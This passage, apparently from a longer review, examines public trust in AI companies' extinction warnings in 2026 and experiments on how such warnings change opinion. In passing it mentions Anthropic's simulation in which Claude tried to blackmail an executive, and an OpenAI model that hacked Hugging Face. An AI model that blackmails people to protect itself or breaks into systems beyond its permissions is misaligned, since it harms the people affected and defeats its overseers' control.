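The same poll shows that people can distrust these leaders and still fear AI. If 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders, at least 47% must have been in both groups (73 + 74 − 100). Similarly, coastal residents in South Carolina went on fearing hurricanes while paying little attention to their governor. Some people may even fear AI more because they distrust those in charge of it. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

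Much of the suspicion of AI companies predates the September warnings, so false alarms in September cannot have caused it. In a CBS News (2026) survey of 13–15 May, 78% thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they were doing so to replace human workers. But most people evidently don't see the companies as simply malicious, since 71% thought they wanted to make scientific and medical advances. At least 49% (78 + 71 − 100) must have thought the companies wanted both power and these advances.

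People can also distrust AI leaders without thinking they are lying about the danger. In Politico's poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed it, and 26% said the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Only about a quarter of Quinnipiac's respondents expressed trust or had no opinion. If the two samples were alike, at least a quarter of Americans think the leaders are sincere about extinction and still do not trust them.

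### The argument that the warnings are marketing

People who call the warnings marketing are making the criti-hype argument. They argue that if talk of deadly power helps sell AI, a company gains from a warning whether or not the danger is real, so the warning is no evidence of danger. The argument gained some force in September because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

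Executives plausibly have a motive to exaggerate the danger, but that makes their warnings weaker evidence without making them worthless, unless they would be equally likely to give them whether or not the danger was real. Suppose a listener puts the chance of serious danger at 20%, and thinks an executive would be 90% likely to warn of it if it were real and 60% likely to do so for publicity if it were not. On hearing the warning, the listener should raise the estimate to about 27%. Sceptics are right that executives' warnings deserve no more than this small increase. The listener should lower the estimate below 20% only if executives were more likely to warn when there was no danger.

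The argument fits Coxon much less well. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic about four months after joining, two months before his equity would have vested (become his to keep), and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He also denied that the warning was a "marketing stunt" and said that executives were more fearful in private than in public, where they chose their words to "sound sensible". This is one man's account of private conversations, but if it is accurate, the executives were playing down the danger in public, which is the opposite of what criti-hype predicts.

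Marks's remark about senior employees fits both views. They know more about what the models can do, which would explain their greater concern if the danger is real. They also tend to own more of the company, which would explain it if the concern is good for business.

Giving up money is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right. A single resignation is also less informative than it seems, because the industry employs so many people. If there were 3,000 researchers and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of resigning in alarm over a danger that did not exist, the chance of at least one such resignation would be about 95% (1 − 0.999^3000). This argument applies less to Hubinger's reply, since very few people hold a job like his. However, people who choose to work on alignment were probably worried about it before they started.

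People rejected the warnings for different reasons. Some suspected the companies of marketing, and many of these people would welcome strict regulation. Trump suspected a political campaign that helped China, and wanted the companies to build faster. A senior Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop". Evidence that answers one of these objections may not answer another. Coxon's lost equity is a good reply to someone who suspects a sales pitch, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks the forecast itself is absurd.

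### The charge of inconsistency

Some of Anthropic's harshest critics believe its warnings but object to what the company does about them. In November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement that Amodei signed in 2023, organised a second statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its complaint was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster signed it. They could agree that the company's conduct didn't match its words without agreeing on whether the danger was real.

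Critics can point to Anthropic's former pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that the company has removed it. Such a pledge would have distinguished a company that meant its warnings from one that did not, so dropping it was bound to damage Anthropic's credibility. Around the start of September, Anthropic also said that it had not shared Claude Mythos 5.1 with safety bodies outside the United States, including Britain's AI Security Institute, whose tests had provided the best independent check on Mythos Preview in the spring. About a week later, Amodei promised access for outside evaluators.

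Stanciuc offers a defence, calling the situation "not hypocrisy but a trap". Each company might prefer that everyone stop, but a company that stops alone gives the lead to whichever rival is least worried. By this reasoning, an employee can believe that AI may kill everyone and still think it right to keep building it. Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the danger, but Hubinger stayed and Coxon left.

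The defence is coherent, but any company that wanted to keep going could also use it. It also depends on rivals being certain to continue, which is less plausible when Musk and Altman are endorsing the same slowdown. Listeners can better judge a company by how it acts when caution would not give rivals the lead. For example, it can support rules that would bind every company, or let outsiders inspect its work.

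Inconsistency also has legal consequences. In November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. They cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. If courts treat such warnings as admissions, executives will have a reason to stop giving them. Any who continued would be more believable because they would be taking a legal risk, but the public would hear less from the people who know the systems best.

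### Whether costly action restores credibility

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Anthropic's continuing smaller-scale research and the lack of similar announcements from its competitors presumably explain much of the difference.

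That estimate measures how much safer the delay makes the world. How much the delay should change anyone's opinion of Amodei depends instead on what the company gave up. A large sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity even if it achieves almost nothing, as may be true of Coxon's resignation if Anthropic replaced him within the month. Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic sacrificed by delaying training, because it wanted better security anyway, and a company about to sell shares may benefit from looking careful. Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026 is similarly hard to interpret, because a company can have many reasons for putting off a share sale.

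People who suspect marketing can easily explain a small or ambiguous sacrifice as more marketing. An action is more convincing if outsiders can confirm that it happened and if a company that did not believe its own warnings would be unwilling to take it. Permanent access for independent evaluators would be easier to confirm than a training delay, provided that the evaluators are free to publish what they find. An insincere company might also be unwilling to grant that access, since a company with something to hide would not want evaluators there.

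By the end of September, the public had shown little sign of being won over. Quinnipiac published its poll eighteen days after Amodei's slowdown plan, and only 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in AI leaders. That single figure cannot show whether the plan raised or lowered trust, and it predates the training delay by two months. Quinnipiac could repeat the question in 2027, but any change would also reflect other events in between.

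## Experiments on how people respond to AI warnings

The warnings of September 2026 reached so many people at once that pollsters had no good comparison group. Experimenters can create one by choosing at random who reads a warning. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so if their later answers differ by more than chance would explain, reading the warning must be the cause. Several teams have done this with AI warnings. Others have questioned a single group before and after a warning, which is cheaper but leaves more possible explanations for any change.

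### Whether one warning changes minds

Reading a single article can make people rate the danger of AI higher. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation on existential risk ("x-risk"). The experiment split 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One covered only the dangers, one emphasised promising ways to reduce them, and one began with the dangers and then moved to solutions. In the control group, 2% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 9% of those who read only about the dangers.

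Readers also found the frightening article less credible. A single warning can therefore raise belief in a danger while reducing trust in the messenger, even when no prediction has failed. The author urges caution about the results because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article of each kind, so something other than tone may have caused the differences.

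*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying it thinks or decides, changes what readers believe about it. The study found little or no immediate effect. To check that one reading session could change opinions at all, the researchers gave a separate group excerpts from three alarming texts: an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of a simulation in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive. The analysis covers 97 Americans in this group, none with a background in computing, who took part between January and May 2026.

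After reading the articles, participants viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The answers about society were about 147,000 times as probable if opinion had changed as if it had not, and the answers about safety testing were 37 times as probable. The evidence favoured no change in how much people held users or developers responsible for harm, or in whether they expected AI to replace human workers. It was inconclusive on whether opinion had changed about humans losing control of AI, although the articles were largely about that danger.

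A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence that opinion changed, not the size of the change. The result on society is more reliable than the one on safety testing, because people answered the same question before and after reading. The questions about safety testing were different after the reading, which could explain some of the apparent change. Another 718 participants read neutral articles and could have served as a control group, but the main analysis of the alarming texts only compares readers' answers before and after reading.

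AI specialists seem harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them and randomly assigned each to read one of four texts. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the increase could have been due to chance. Only 87 people, about 22 per text, reached the later questions, so the study could have missed a small or moderate effect.

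### An audience at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who attended an event at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent about 35 minutes discussing it with Soares and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares also ran the survey. Of the about 180 people who attended, 89 completed the same anonymous questionnaire before and after the event.

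For the main question, participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The table leaves out one person who had never heard the arguments before.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
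|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People with little familiarity who changed their minds moved by about 20 points on average (12 ÷ 0.6), or one step in the middle of the answer scale. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

Everyone in the audience had chosen to attend a talk on extinction, so they were unlike the general public. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 national poll. People who would never go to such a talk might react quite differently to its arguments. Forty people also answered only the first questionnaire, and if those who disliked the talk were less likely to answer the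 second, the average change is too high.

The lack of a control group also makes it unclear how much of the six-point rise came from the arguments. People may have changed their answers because they had spent an hour thinking about the question, or because they felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. The organisers could have randomly assigned half the audience to answer only before the talk and the other half only after it. Any large difference between the halves would then have come from the event, though some of it might still have been politeness.

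The pattern by familiarity is also less reliable because the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. By then, people surprised by the talk may have decided that they had known little beforehand.

Attendees' estimates before the talk had no significant relationship with familiarity. If repeated warnings made people sceptical, those who had heard the most should have given the lowest estimates. This is only weak evidence against a cry-wolf effect, because people who had tired of such warnings probably did not attend.

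### The claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, also quotes its claim that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Britain's House of Lords likewise said that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

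This claim is based on the idea that attention is limited, so discussing extinction leaves less time for biased decisions, misinformation or lost jobs. Some critics add that the diversion suits technology companies, which would rather discuss a hypothetical future than the harm their products do now. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues had objected to the pause letter on similar grounds.

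Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories about AI's existential risks make ordinary people less concerned about its present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 through the survey platform Prolific, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Depending on their group, participants saw five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

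The table shows how the ratings of people who saw the existential headlines differed from those of the control group.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms within ten years | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
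| Impact of present harms if they occur | 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about three false findings (69 × 0.05), so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, only three differences are statistically significant: both increases in the first row and February's +0.18. Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it and, in one experiment, more capable of causing present harms too.

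The drop of 0.42 in May is the best evidence for the distraction claim, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and the larger June experiment did not replicate it. The simple average of the two results is a fall of less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The June result alone is consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. Extinction stories may therefore distract people very slightly, but a large effect is unlikely.

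The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that people are "much more worried" about present risks. In June, people rated existential risks as less likely than present harms, but they rated the impact of the two as about equal, and the impact of AI's benefits as similar. Taken literally, these ratings mean that people thought the end of humanity would matter about as much as misinformation. They probably treated the scale as a rough measure of importance, so small differences on it do not mean much.

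The experiments also cannot settle whether the claim holds for policymakers. Survey respondents can rate every danger highly, but parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space. Debate about extinction could leave a legislature less time for other subjects even if no voter became less concerned about them. Researchers would have to track bills, hearings and news coverage to test this.

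### Which messages people find most compelling

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction is a poor way to get people to act, partly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They accept that AI could cause human extinction and want to build public demand for regulation, so they look for the most effective message rather than ask whether the public should worry.

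An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person therefore saw each message about three times on average. Because people had to choose between messages, they could not rate all of them as important.

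Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and people more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract calls it the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

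The method only ranks the six themes against each other, so it doesn't show whether any of them would persuade people to act, even the top-ranked theme, jobs. The researchers had no control group and did not count signatures or calls to politicians. Wording also affected the results, since one badly received message about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health theme.

Their own focus groups also cast doubt on whether the winning theme would mobilise people. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. In the Oxford experiment, people who read the frightening article about human extinction were somewhat more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and talk to others about the risks. These were only stated intentions, but the result is hard to reconcile with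 the theory that reminders of death make people avoid the topic.

Stories about extinction can increase people's belief in the danger and still be the least compelling message available. This fits the polls, in which many people think extinction is likely but few treat AI as a political priority. Campaigners who mainly fear extinction also take a risk if they talk about jobs instead, because audiences who later learn of their real concern may doubt their sincerity.

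### Who gives the warning

A warning from a chief executive might persuade people because the executive knows the technology, or put them off because they suspect a sales pitch. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which liberal and conservative men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. In late July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its case for catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

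For the August groups, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and concludes that a real example made the larger danger plausible.

That may well be right, but the firm changed the messenger and the evidence at the same time. In the August script, it also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped. The firm did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules. In the July groups, people supported the six policies it proposed whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

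Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, an older study, suggests that trust in a news outlet also matters. In April 2023, the organisation, which tries to raise awareness of existential risks, showed each of seven news items to a different group of 50 Americans. It asked them before and after which events might cause human extinction. After an article in The Economist, 52% showed greater awareness of AI as a possible cause, compared with about 30% after items from Fox News, which fewer participants trusted.

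With groups of 50, the margin of error on that 22-point gap is about 19 points, so the gap is only just larger than chance would usually produce. The items also differed in more than their source. Two appeared in Time, but the one by Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 points and the other raised it by about 4, a difference the outlet's reputation can't explain. The study also had no control group.

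Researchers must vary the messenger and the message independently to separate their effects, so that some people read an executive's warning and others read the same words from an academic or a politician. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) reports a representative American survey that used this kind of design to study messages about racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models. None of the studies reviewed here applied it to warnings of extinction.

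None of these experiments varied the stated probability of a catastrophe either. A researcher could show half of a sample Evan Hubinger's estimate that the chance of one within a decade is above 10%, and show the other half the same warning with "could" in place of the number. People trust tornado warnings more when they include the odds, but this may not hold for AI, because tornadoes are a familiar danger and a figure for human extinction might sound like guesswork.

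### Why these studies cannot detect a cry-wolf effect

A cry-wolf effect needs at least two warnings, and the first has to prove wrong before the second arrives. In the experiments on AI, people read one text or attended one event and answered questions shortly afterwards, before any of its predictions had time to fail.

Random assignment spreads participants' earlier exposure to AI warnings evenly across the groups, so it cancels out when researchers compare them. Suppose a warning would have raised concern by 10 points in 2022, and years of false alarms have since cut its effect to 5. An experiment in 2026 would correctly measure a 5-point effect, but nobody could tell from that result that the effect had once been twice as large.

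None of the studies reviewed here tested repeated AI warnings that failed to come true. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) tested a single message about AI and notes that longer studies would be needed to measure the cumulative effect of repeated or contradictory messages. Hou and colleagues also leave open how continued exposure to a way of describing AI might affect people.

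An experiment could give everyone the same new warning but vary what they read before it. One group would first read an AI forecast for a specific date that had turned out wrong. A second would read the same forecast before its date had passed, and a third would read something unrelated. If the first group responded less to the new warning than the second, the failed forecast would be the likely cause. If the first two groups responded equally, but less than the third, the cause would be fatigue from warnings in general. Researchers would need to measure belief and trust separately, because the frightening article in the Oxford study moved them in opposite directions.

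Reading an invented forecast in one sitting would be a poor substitute for seeing years of real headlines. A more realistic test could follow the same people for months, using short-term forecasts about AI that come true or fail during the study. The icy-road experiments did something similar over 60 simulated nights.

The simpler version would be affordable. If about half of people express concern, an experiment needs about 1,570 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two groups. Three groups would require about 4,700 participants, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third experiment.
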